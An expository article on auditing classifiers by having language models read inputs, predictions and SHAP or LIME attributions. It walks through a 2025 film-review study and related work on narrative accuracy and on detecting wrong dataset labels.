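# Auditing Classifiers with Language Models That Read Feature Attributions

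## How a prediction, an attribution and a language model form an audit

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input one label from a fixed set: "positive" or "negative" for a film review, "grant" or "refuse" for a loan application, the name of an animal for a photograph. Many classifiers are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and nobody can follow their calculations from input to label by eye. Attribution methods partly address this by giving each part of an input (a word, a field on a form, a patch of an image) a signed score for how much it pushed the classifier towards or away from its prediction.

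Raw attribution scores are hard to read, so several research groups have used large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to turn them into prose that a loan applicant could follow. The same setup can be used for auditing if the language model reads the input, prediction and scores together and flags cases where they do not fit, which a person then reviews. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu (2025), in *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models*, built such a system for film reviews and, while trying to make explanations readable, found reviews that they believe are mislabelled. Very few studies have run the whole process, and most of the evidence concerns its individual steps.

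### What a test score leaves open

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set. They hold back some labelled examples, train on the rest, and count how often the classifier's label matches the recorded one on the held-back examples. Both sets come from the same collection, so they can share shortcuts, which are features that go with the label in the training data but are not what the label means. Test sets often contain the same shortcuts as the training data, according to the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), so a classifier that relies on one keeps its high score.

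In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94.0% test accuracy. Its predictions relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On separately collected web pages about the same two subjects, accuracy dropped to 57.3%, not far above chance. The researchers then removed many of the misleading words by hand and retrained the classifier. Test accuracy fell to 88.6% but accuracy on the web pages rose to 69.0%, so anyone choosing between the two classifiers by test score would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

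Audio classifiers can also learn shortcuts. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to only the "happy" clips in a speech dataset. The classifier's AUC for "happy" (the chance that it ranks a random happy clip above a random other clip) rose from 0.761 to 0.943, presumably because coughs are easier to detect than happiness. Shortcuts can also arise unintentionally. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) recounts earlier work in which a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent segments of the recordings.

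A developer who already suspects a shortcut can test for it without attribution scores. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, uses classifiers that receive only metadata; if they do well, the benchmark deserves scrutiny. This kind of test requires the developer to know which shortcut to look for, whereas attribution scores can reveal one that nobody had thought of, as they did with "Posting".

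Accuracy is also calculated as if every recorded label were correct. A correct prediction therefore counts as an error when the label is wrong, and a wrong prediction counts as correct when it matches a wrong label.

### Why people cannot simply read the scores

People can audit a classifier by reading explanations of its predictions when there are only a few to read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, 12 of whom named snow as a possible cue. After the students saw explanations for the same ten predictions, 25 of them named it.

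Attributions are hard to check by hand at scale. In another experiment from the same work, people without machine-learning training marked misleading words in ten documents at a time, with ten words shown for each document, and took 3.6 minutes per round. At that pace, the 50,000 film reviews in the collection that Lungu and Trăușan-Matu used would take 300 hours, even with only ten words shown per review. Some of those reviews run past 300 words, and the attribution methods generally score every word. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu found the full lists very difficult to inspect by hand.

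Ribeiro and colleagues assumed that a user has the patience for only a few explanations, so they wrote a procedure that picks cases that together cover the features that matter most often. The procedure is suited to finding shortcuts, because they recur, but it will almost certainly miss a single wrong label among thousands. To find that label, a person or a program has to go through every record, which is the practical argument for using a language model.

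### The record

The language model in this role is the screener. For each case it works on a record with up to four entries, to which it adds a fifth:

- $x$, the input, such as the text of a review;
- $y$, the recorded label, if there is one (a new loan application has none);
- $f(x)$, the classifier's prediction, often with a probability;
- $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$, the attribution, with one score for each of the $d$ parts of the input;
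- the screener's output: a flag or no flag, normally with a reason in words.

A flag is the screener's statement that the record contains a discrepancy and that someone should review it. It settles nothing by itself.

This arrangement is looser than the one auditing theorists have studied. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a protocol in which an auditor sends an input to the owner of a hidden model and receives the label and an explanation. The auditor repeats this until it can answer a yes-or-no question about the whole model, such as whether changing one feature ever changes a prediction. It must answer "yes" with high probability when the model has the property to more than a set degree, and must always answer "no" when the model lacks it. A screener does not choose its inputs, judges one record at a time, and has no such guarantee.

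In theory, an explanation's usefulness to an auditor depends on its type. If the hidden model is linear, a single counterfactual explanation (the nearest input that would have received the other label) is enough to answer the auditor's question. Anchor explanations, which describe a region of inputs that all receive the same label, may in the worst case add no information beyond the labels, even when they are entirely truthful. The theorems of Yadav and colleagues do not cover SHAP or LIME, the two attribution methods that matter most in what follows, so the evidence for those has to come from experiments.

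### SHAP

SHAP borrows a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are the parts of the input. As Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, present it, the score of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

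where $F$ is the set of all parts, $S$ is any group of parts without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when it knows only the parts in $S$. The square bracket holds the change that $i$ makes by joining the group. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The whole sum is therefore the average effect of adding $i$, over every order in which one could add the parts.

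Two words are enough to see it work. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of "positive":

| Words the classifier has | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 |
| "cold" alone | 0.30 |
| "fine" alone | 0.90 |
| both | 0.60 |

Adding "cold" first lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.30, a change of −0.20. Adding it after "fine" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, a change of −0.30. The score for "cold" is the average of the two changes, −0.25. "Fine" adds 0.40 when it is added first and 0.30 when it is added after "cold", so its score is +0.35. The two scores sum to +0.10, the difference between the probability with no words (0.50) and with both (0.60).

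Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two further conditions. The first is that an absent feature scores zero. The second is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score does not fall.

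"Cold" lowers the classifier's output by 0.20 on its own and by 0.30 when "fine" is also present, but a screener given only the average, −0.25, cannot recover either figure. This loss matters for words like "not", whose effect depends entirely on the words around them.

Exact SHAP scores also take too much computation for most text. The formula uses every subset of the parts, and 20 words have more than a million subsets. For 300 words, the number of subsets has 91 digits. Programs therefore estimate the scores from a sample of subsets, or use faster methods for particular kinds of model. They also need a way to represent a missing word, since most classifiers cannot take an input with gaps. Lundberg and Lee average over the values that the missing features might take. In practice, this often involves assuming that features vary independently of each other, which words in real sentences do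 not.

### LIME and heatmaps

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of one input. For text it goes like this:

1. Alter: make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of its words deleted.
2. Query: run the classifier on every copy and note the output.
3. Weight: let copies close to the original count for more than copies with little left of it.
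4. Fit: find the linear model, with a limited number of words, that comes closest to the classifier's outputs on the weighted copies. Its coefficients are the scores.

In symbols, the last step minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros that marks which words survive in it, $g$ is the linear model, and the weight $\pi_x$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original grows. The user sets the width $\sigma$.

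With equal weight on all four versions of the two-word input, the fit gives scores of −0.25 and +0.35, the same as SHAP. If the original instead gets a weight of 1, the one-word versions ½ each and the empty version ¼, the scores change to −0.27 and +0.33 even though the classifier is the same, and they no longer add up to 0.10.

Two runs can differ because the copies are random. If one run never draws "cold" alone, the linear model matches the three remaining outputs exactly and scores the words −0.30 and +0.40. A run that misses "fine" alone gives −0.20 and +0.30. Neither omission would occur with two words and thousands of copies, but a 300-word review has some 10⁹⁰ possible versions, and Ribeiro and colleagues drew at most 15,000 copies in the experiments they describe. Fixing the random seed, the exception that *Green LIME* (2025) allows for, makes a run repeatable but does not make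 its scores more accurate. The size of the effect varies. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), ten runs on each of 100 images agreed rather well on the order of the top patches, at 0.889 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

For images, the parts are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The attribution method greys out patches, or replaces them with an average of their surroundings, and measures how the prediction changes. A heatmap colours each patch by its score, so a viewer can see whether the high scores fall on the animal or on the snow behind it.

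### Where a record can fail to fit

The input, label, prediction, attribution and written explanation form ten possible pairs, and a mismatch in any pair is a discrepancy. Comparing predictions with labels doesn't need a language model, because it only involves counting errors. Four of the other pairs are the most interesting. The examples are invented.

The label may conflict with the input, as when a dataset labels the review "A warm, funny film that I would gladly see again" as "negative". The error probably came from whoever assigned the label, or from a rule that converted star ratings into labels. The screener can also be wrong, especially when the reviewer is being ironic.

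The prediction can also clash with the input, as when the classifier marks the review "I expected to hate this and I was wrong" as "negative". The first explanation to consider is a classifier error. Another is that the classifier never received the whole text, because the program that feeds it truncates long inputs. The screener may also have misread again. If the dataset has a correct label for the review, a simple error count would have caught the case, so the screener is useful mainly where labels are missing or wrong.

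When an attribution doesn't fit the input, the source of the problem is harder to identify. Suppose the classifier rightly calls "Saw it on Tuesday. A wonderful film." positive, and the scores are +0.40 for "Tuesday" and +0.05 for "wonderful". Either the classifier has learned a shortcut or the attribution method has put the weight in the wrong place, and the record is the same in both cases. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's problems, makes a related point that when scores are unstable, a reader cannot know whether the explainer or the model is the cause. To investigate the mismatch, an auditor needs to go back to the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heatmap over a text as a claim about which parts matter, and describe a test other researchers use, in which they erase the top-scoring part and run the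 model again. If the probability drops sharply without "Tuesday", the classifier was relying on it. If the probability hardly changes, the attribution becomes more suspect, but the test isn't conclusive because another word may carry the same signal.

The last of the four arises when a language model writes a narrative, a prose explanation based on the scores. For example, "fine" scores +0.35, but the language model writes that it counted against the review. This is a sign error, and the classifier and the attribution may both be correct. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, check for errors of sign, rank (the narrative puts the wrong feature first) and value (the narrative gives a student's rating for going out as 5 when the data has 4). One language model extracts the narrative's claims about sign, rank and value into a table, and an ordinary rule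 compares the table with the SHAP scores. The extraction step can also go wrong. In a test for *How good is my story?* (2024), 8 of 60 narratives were flagged after extraction. Seven contained real mistakes or wording too ambiguous to settle, and the eighth was flagged because the extraction model made an error.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two properties that people easily run together. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually drove the prediction. It is plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that it can do so whether or not the model was right. For an audit the combinations look like this:

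| | Attribution looks reasonable | Attribution looks odd |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | No defect in the weights | A real defect, such as a shortcut |
| Unfaithful | A defect can stay hidden | A false alarm about the classifier |

A screener that sees only the record can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement of an explanation measures only plausibility, because a person who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and need no explanation. The same reasoning should apply to a language model that judges explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind in some settings. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending, finds the explanation convincing and takes it for the model's actual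 reasoning.

A screener could catch many errors even if the attributions were not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, even though the highlights would have no connection to how the model works. Testing faithfulness requires evidence from the classifier itself, obtained either by erasing input features or by building classifiers whose important features are known beforehand. Ribeiro and colleagues built classifiers that used at most ten features per input, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features.

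Narratives add a second point at which an explanation can be unfaithful. He and Martens call a narrative faithful if it matches the SHAP table, and they assume the table is faithful to the model. A narrative that accurately restates a wrong attribution therefore passes their check. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) studies classifiers that return written reasons with their labels, and it also treats whether an explanation caused the decision as an open problem.

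### Restating and judging

A language model can either restate a list of scores or judge them. When it restates them, it should leave out its own opinion of the film, the applicant or the classifier. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu found that their language models kept commenting on whether a word should have counted the way it did. They wrote a stricter prompt that told the models to stick to the output and leave out side comments, which helped, but only partly. The comments got in the way of readable explanations, but an auditor would want them because an audit involves judging the scores.

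Restating the scores is the easier task to check, since a rule can compare every claim with them, and language models vary widely in how accurately they do it. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five models explain unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education from the top three SHAP features. The narratives gave the correct direction for between 71.2% of features (gpt-4o-mini) and 98.6% (claude-sonnet-4-6). The most frequent error was a "plausible falsehood", a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP scores, often because the language model's prior assumptions about the world overrode them.

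A screener also needs those expectations to find "Tuesday" odd. No prompt can remove them for one purpose and keep them for the other, so splitting the work is probably safer. One call restates the scores and a rule checks the result, while a separate call judges the record from the original scores and never from the narrative. A screener that works from a narrative with a sign error may flag the classifier for something it did not do, or may find nothing wrong because the error has made the scores look sensible.

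## Film reviews: the 2025 study that found wrong labels and a misweighted word

Lungu and Trăușan-Matu asked three language models to restate attribution scores for the general public and were not trying to build a screener. The researchers noticed the doubtful labels themselves while reading the results. Their study is therefore evidence that reading the input, prediction and scores together turns up errors, though people did much of the reading.

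### The classifier and its errors

The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of the language model BERT. It had already been trained on SST-2, a collection made up mostly of short sentences and phrases from reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu ran it without further training on all 50,000 reviews in the IMDB collection, half labelled positive and half negative. These reviews are typically longer and more complex than anything in SST-2.

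The classifier's answer matched the recorded label for 88.96% of the reviews. Its precision, the share of reviews it called positive that had a positive label, was 0.9154. Its recall, the share of positive-labelled reviews it called positive, was 0.8586. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu print no counts, but they follow from these figures. Of the 25,000 reviews labelled positive, the classifier called 25,000 × 0.8586 = 21,465 positive, so it must have called 21,465 / 0.9154 ≈ 23,449 reviews positive in total.

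| Recorded label | Called positive | Called negative |
|---|---|---|
| positive | 21,465 | 3,535 |
| negative | 1,984 | 23,016 |

The errors come to 5,519, or 11.04% of the collection, which agrees with the reported accuracy.

### Prompts that began with house prices

The prompt design comes from Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024), who in *LLMs for XAI* had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turn SHAP scores into short narratives about house prices and students' results. They assembled each prompt from blocks that introduced what the model predicts, set a task and gave the scores. They tested five prompts on three cases from each of two datasets and collected three responses per prompt for each case, which gave 90 narratives for each language model. The researchers themselves rated the narratives for soundness, from 0 for at least one objective error to 2 for none. GPT-4 averaged 1.789 and GPT-3.5 averaged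 1.211. They think high-stakes decisions would require a score of 2 every time.

Lungu and Trăușan-Matu kept the blocks and the number of prompts. They applied them to SHAP, LIME and a third method, Anchors, and gave the results to ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA. They did not name exact versions, but they cited GPT-4, the Claude 3 family and the first LLaMA, all from 2023 or 2024.

| Prompt | House prices and students, 2024 | Film reviews, 2025 |
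|---|---|---|
| P1 | Basic request | Basic request |
| P2 | For readers new to machine learning, in a conversational tone | For readers new to machine learning, friendly and succinct |
| P3 | Compare the case with the average and stress each feature's importance | Add detail on the most important features (SHAP and LIME only) |
| P4 | Leave out all values | Describes the format of the scores |
| P5 | State all values | Be objective, with no personal reasons or side comments |

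All five film prompts also told the language model to leave out the numbers.

The task was much harder with film reviews than with houses. Zytek and colleagues passed on only the three features with the largest scores, while the film prompts had to include the scores for a whole review.

Neither set of printed prompts has a slot for the prediction. This matters more for film reviews, where the narrative has to explain why a classifier answered "negative", than for houses, where a feature that adds $12,758 to the price does so whatever the final price is. With the SHAP version of the film prompt, a language model could in principle recover the prediction by adding every score to the base value, which is the classifier's output before any words count. The LIME version doesn't include a base value.

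Zytek and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 20 people compared their best-rated narratives with bar charts of the same scores. Twelve preferred the narratives and four preferred the charts. Participants also rated the narratives higher for helping them know when to trust the algorithm, at 3.86 out of 5 against 3.09. These results are opinions, and the study did not test whether readers of the narratives caught more of the algorithm's mistakes, which an auditor would want to know.

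### Why they dropped Anchors

Anchors explains a prediction with a rule instead of scores. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in 2018, two years after LIME. For text, an anchor is a set of words from the input that is enough, with high probability, to keep the prediction the same even if the other words change. The method rates a candidate set $A$ by two quantities:

$$\text{precision}(A) = P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ contains } A\bigr), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P\bigl(z \text{ contains } A\bigr)$$

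where $x$ is the input and $z$ is a randomly altered copy of it. (This precision concerns the classifier's agreement with itself and has nothing to do with the recorded labels.) As *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) describes the procedure, Anchors looks for the set with the greatest coverage among those that reach a required precision. An earlier version of the idea, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looks for the shortest rule that reaches it. Both estimate precision from a sample of altered copies, because an exact calculation is out of reach.

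An anchor can omit a word that affects the classifier's output, as the two-word input from the previous section shows. The classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.60 with both "cold" and "fine", and 0.90 with "fine" alone. It predicts "positive" whenever "fine" is present, so "fine" by itself is an anchor with a precision of 1. If every version of the input is equally likely, the anchor's coverage is ½. The anchor omits "cold", although "cold" has a SHAP score of −0.25.

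Anchors can also contain words that seem to support the opposite label. *A Sea of Words* (2022) gives the example of a positive review that includes "The service is not bad, prices are fine." The review's anchor is "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. "Bad" is presumably there because "not" comes before it, but readers can't tell that from the list alone.

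Lungu and Trăușan-Matu found that language models given anchors without scores generally made up their own account of whether each word had counted for or against the film. "Not", for example, appeared in many anchors, but a review can contain both "not bad" and "would not watch again". The researchers also objected that a few words capture very little of a long review. They concluded that narratives written from anchors were untrustworthy and left the method out of the main runs.

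Those are good reasons not to write narratives from anchors, but they matter less in an audit. If "Tuesday" alone were enough to keep a review classified as positive 97% of the time, an auditor would see the shortcut at once and could confirm it by running the classifier again. The prompts also put Anchors at a disadvantage because they included the words, the precision and the coverage, but not the prediction that the words were supposed to guarantee.

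### The doubtful labels

In several cases where the classifier's prediction differed from the recorded label, the researchers read the review and agreed with the classifier, suggesting that the labels were wrong. One of the two examples they print is a review labelled negative that calls the film *Chairman of the Board* a masterpiece and gives it 10/10. The other, labelled positive, regrets that the television series *Buddy Faro* "never had a chance".

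Both examples are ambiguous. The first reviewer's praise is so lavish that it may be sarcastic. The second reviewer says the series had a good premise and great actors, so the regret may be that it ended early. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu say only that they believe the labels are wrong, and they report no check by a second reader.

A simple program could have shown a person both reviews without SHAP, LIME or a language model, by listing every review whose prediction and label differ. That list would have 5,519 entries and would miss any wrong label that the classifier had repeated. A screener could make the list more useful by separating the reviews that the classifier misread from those with the wrong label. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu write that their process let them notice discrepancies quickly, but they did not compare it with reading the review and the prediction alone. It is far from obvious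 that the attribution scores helped, because a reader decides whether a review is favourable by reading it, and the scores only add which words led the classifier to its answer.

### "Decent"

The misweighted word is "decent", in an invented review: "Would never watch again. Absolutely terrible overall. The ending was decent." The classifier gave "decent" a larger score than all the negative phrases combined. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu suspect that one mildly positive word can tip a review of fewer than 50 words towards "positive". They report that the classifier misread negative reviews this short as positive much more often, but give no numbers. This weakness is slightly surprising because the classifier learned from short phrases.

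The misweighted word is a more convincing find than the wrong labels. When a classifier rightly calls a review positive and "Tuesday" gets the top score, the attribution method may be at fault. The example given for "decent", however, is a wrong prediction, and only the review's last sentence could plausibly have led the classifier to "positive".

The size of the score for "decent" is weaker evidence than it looks, because SHAP scores add up to the difference between the base value and the output. If the base value is neutral and the classifier answers "positive", the positive scores have to outweigh the negative ones, and this review has hardly any other word that could account for them. The researchers could have tested the explanation by deleting "decent" and running the classifier again, but they don't report doing so.

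When the prompt allowed comments, the language models also pointed out the abnormal weight on "decent". A screener should catch such problems, but the researchers had found this one by inspecting the scores, and the review was written to be easy to judge. Prompt P5 would have prohibited the comment. The other four prompts asked for a narrative and did not ask whether the record made sense, so a language model that didn't mention a discrepancy may have been following its instructions. The study therefore doesn't show how many discrepancies the language models would have caught if asked.

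### What the language models got wrong

Claude's failure is the most serious one for an audit. When the classifier was wrong, Claude sometimes based its explanation on the words that supported the correct sentiment, as if the classifier had predicted it. This happened partly because the prompt did not state the prediction and the review itself supported the opposite sentiment. But when the researchers told Claude what the classifier had predicted, Claude changed the passage that named the prediction and left its account of the important words unchanged. When they lifted the ban on numbers, Claude still gave stronger values for the sentiment opposite to the prediction.

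The error in the second explanation cannot be attributed to a missing prediction. An auditor who read it would get a coherent account of a decision the classifier never made, with no sign of the error. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu saw no such problem with ChatGPT or LLaMA.

Arithmetic was a more general weakness. SHAP and LIME score individual words, but a phrase like "never watch again" makes more sense as a unit, so the language models tried to score whole phrases. They usually reported single-word scores correctly, but they often added them up wrongly or gave the first word's score as the phrase's score. LLaMA seemed to do this best. In one explanation of a negative prediction, ChatGPT called a segment with a score of −0.174 the most influential, then mentioned another with about twice that score.

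The researchers point out that the instruction to leave out numbers would have hidden this mistake. A reader would have learned which phrase supposedly mattered most but had no way to check it. The simplest remedy is to have an ordinary program add the scores and rank the phrases before the language model sees them. Even a correct total only approximates a phrase's effect, because each word's SHAP score is an average that includes versions of the review where the rest of the phrase is missing.

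### The numbers behind the claims

Lungu and Trăușan-Matu report 480 runs, which they calculate by multiplying three language models, two attribution methods and five prompts by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2. The four twos stand for two reviews of each outcome: positive reviews classified as positive, negative reviews classified as negative, and the two kinds of error. These twos should be added, which gives eight reviews and a total of 3 × 2 × 5 × 8 = 240 runs. The figure of 480 would be right if they had used four reviews of each outcome.

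They estimate that including Anchors would have brought the total to about 500 runs, which does not fit either version. Four of the five prompts apply to Anchors, so it would have added 96 runs to 240, for a total of 336, or 192 to 480, for 672.

The number of reviews matters more than the number of runs, since thirty explanations of one review cover only that review. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu describe the patterns they saw as frequent and, to a degree, general, but those patterns come from eight real reviews, or 16 at most, plus an unstated number of invented ones. The prediction and the label disagreed for only half of the real reviews. The "several" mislabelled reviews must therefore have been a large share of those four or eight cases, unless the researchers found them outside the counted runs.

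Lungu and Trăușan-Matu inspected the output by hand and did not count how many reviews were flagged, what share of the flags were right, or what share of the real errors were flagged. Their study therefore does not measure how well the screening worked.

Their closing remark about bias is also hard to square with their own figures. They write that the classifier misreads long reviews as "positive" about five times as often as it misreads them as "negative". Over the whole collection the errors lean the other way, with 3,535 positive reviews called negative and 1,984 negative reviews called positive. (This assumes that they calculated precision and recall for the "positive" class, as is usual. If they used the "negative" class, the two counts swap, and the lean towards "positive" is still less than two to one.)

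The remark could be true of long reviews alone. Long reviews can contain at most 1,984 errors towards "positive", so at a ratio of five to one they would contain fewer than 400 errors towards "negative". The remaining errors towards "negative", more than 3,100, would have to come from reviews of 300 words or fewer. If errors on very short reviews also lean towards "positive", as the researchers claim, errors on the reviews in between would have to lean heavily towards "negative". Lungu and Trăușan-Matu had already sorted the reviews into four length groups, but they do not include a table of errors by length, which would settle the matter.

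### Whether newer models do better

Other studies offer partial evidence on these failures. They test language models on SHAP scores for records such as loans and exam results, with a few features at a time, so none repeats the film task.

Stating the prediction in the prompt seems to prevent the crudest form of Claude's mistake. *How good is my story?* already included the prediction in its prompt in 2024, and He and Martens adapted that prompt. Van den Bulck and colleagues also supplied the predicted probability, and four of their five language models repeated it correctly in every narrative. The fifth, the small ministral-14b, did not always do so on one of the four datasets.

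A language model can state the right prediction and still misreport the reasons for it. He and Martens found errors of rank, sign or value in 31 of 100 narratives by DeepSeek-V3. Some of these errors arose because the SHAP scores went against common sense. In one case, a lack of family support had counted in favour of a student passing, but the narrative presented it as a disadvantage. Claude had likewise given more weight to its own reading of the review than to the scores.

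He and Martens used a rule to compare each narrative with the scores and passed the errors back to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two rounds of revision reduced the number of faulty narratives from 30 to 3. (The count started at 30 because Claude extracted the claims slightly differently from DeepSeek.) A rule of this kind can only check whether a narrative matches the scores, so it would not detect that "decent" had too much weight.

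Models still sometimes name the wrong top feature, though less often than before. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that claude-sonnet-4-6 put 92.4% of the top features in the right order of importance and gpt-4o-mini 72.5%, even though the prompt gave SHAP scores for only three features and had already ranked them. Models also still add comments that the prompt didn't request. When claude-sonnet-4-6 explained rejections from law school, it sometimes added that the applicant's gender and race had played no role.

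*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) followed up the house-price study with a second language model that grades narratives against the scores. An early version of this grader, built on GPT-4o, regularly missed a wrong direction when the numbers were right, so the researchers added an explicit instruction to check for that error. The final version agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 narratives and marked one of the 16 inaccurate ones as accurate. These results probably overstate the grader's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the prompt on the same 50 narratives until agreement was high enough.

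On other material, the grader made a mistake much like Claude's. In the scores for one mushroom, its lack of odour and broad gills counted as signs that it was poisonous. A narrative reported this correctly, but the grader marked it as inaccurate. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o was being cautious about a dangerous subject.

No language model in these studies had to add scores, so the studies don't show whether newer models would avoid ChatGPT's errors with phrases. They also provide little evidence about long texts, such as a long film review with hundreds of scores. When He and Martens raised the number of features in each narrative from four to eight, accuracy fell noticeably for most of the language models, both before and after the revisions. Only DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was almost as accurate with eight features as with four after the revisions.

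## Wrong labels: checking whether a flagged example is really mislabelled

When a classifier's prediction differs from the recorded label, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. Someone has to label the example again, preferably without knowing either answer, and sometimes finds that no single label fits. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu's classifier disagreed with the label on 5,519 film reviews. Rereading that many takes a long time, so it helps to pick out the most suspicious cases first. The best-known method for picking them out uses neither attributions nor a language model.

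### Confident learning

The method in *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) needs only the recorded labels and a classifier's probabilities. The probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning that each example's probabilities come from a classifier that did not train on it, because a classifier may memorise the wrong labels it trains on. Developers usually split the data into several parts and predict each part with a classifier trained on the others.

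Each class then gets its own threshold. For class $j$ it is the average probability that the classifier gives to $j$ over the examples that carry the label $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j; x)$$

where $X_j$ is the set of examples labelled $j$. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 for "positive" and 0.70 for "negative". A review labelled negative that gets 0.85 for "positive" is a disagreement but not a suspect, because this classifier is usually surer than that about positive reviews. A review labelled positive that gets 0.75 for "negative" is a suspect. A simple list of disagreements would include both.

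The method next counts, for each pair of classes, the examples that carry one label but reach the other's threshold. Examples that reach several thresholds are assigned to the class with the highest probability, and those that reach none are left out. The method then scales up the counts to account for the examples left out. For example, if 1,000 reviews are labelled "positive", and 760 of them count as positive and 40 as negative, the method estimates that 40/800 × 1,000 = 50 of the 1,000 are mislabelled. Adding up these estimates gives a total for the whole dataset. A later study of test sets ranked examples by the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other label, then flagged the lowest-ranked examples, up to the estimated total.

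The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the individual example. This is reasonable for photographs, where people confuse similar classes, such as leopards and jaguars, more often than dissimilar ones. It is less convincing for film reviews, where an ironic or mixed review is surely more likely to get a doubtful label than a straightforward review.

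### What people found in the flagged examples

That later study, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), covered ten widely used datasets. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed only a sample of the flagged examples. Each worker chose the recorded label, the classifier's suggested label, both or neither, with the two labels shown in random order. The researchers counted the recorded label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it.

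| Test set | Flagged examples checked | Counted as wrong | Majority for the suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 18 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 1,428 |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 22 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 173 |
| Amazon Reviews (sample) | 1,000 | 732 | 302 |

On average the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels across the ten datasets were wrong.

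The published error rate for IMDB is 2.90%, or 725 of 25,000 reviews. But the workers favoured the opposite label in only 173 of those cases, which is 0.7% of the test set and 13% of the flags. They reached no majority on the other 552, which suggests that those reviews were unclear rather than mislabelled, and that changing their labels would be guesswork.

The method also misses many errors. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with the workers' five, and found label problems in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Because about nine in ten images were unflagged, the researchers raised their estimate of label errors from 6% to nearly 20%. They did not check the unflagged film reviews this way.

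*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a larger check of the same kind, comparing automatic flags with a review of 40,000 scanned pages. The reviewers found a wrong or unsure label on 11.8% of the pages. The classifiers repeated most of the wrong labels, so flagging every page where prediction and label differed caught only 23.5% to 38.4% of them, depending on the classifier. Between 38.3% and 53.3% of the flags were right.

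Tests with artificial errors make the problem look easier than it is. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) scores a newer method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. On CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs, the method scored 0.993 when the researchers had swapped 20% of the labels at random, but 0.912 on human labellers' mistakes.

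### Language models as label checkers

A language model can label an example without having trained on the dataset's labels, so it is less likely to repeat their mistakes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon et al., 2024) averaged the answers of four language models, each given four prompts, on whether a text was factually consistent with its source. For 160 examples from each of four datasets, the combined answer differed from the recorded label in 17.5% to 39.4% of cases, depending on the dataset.

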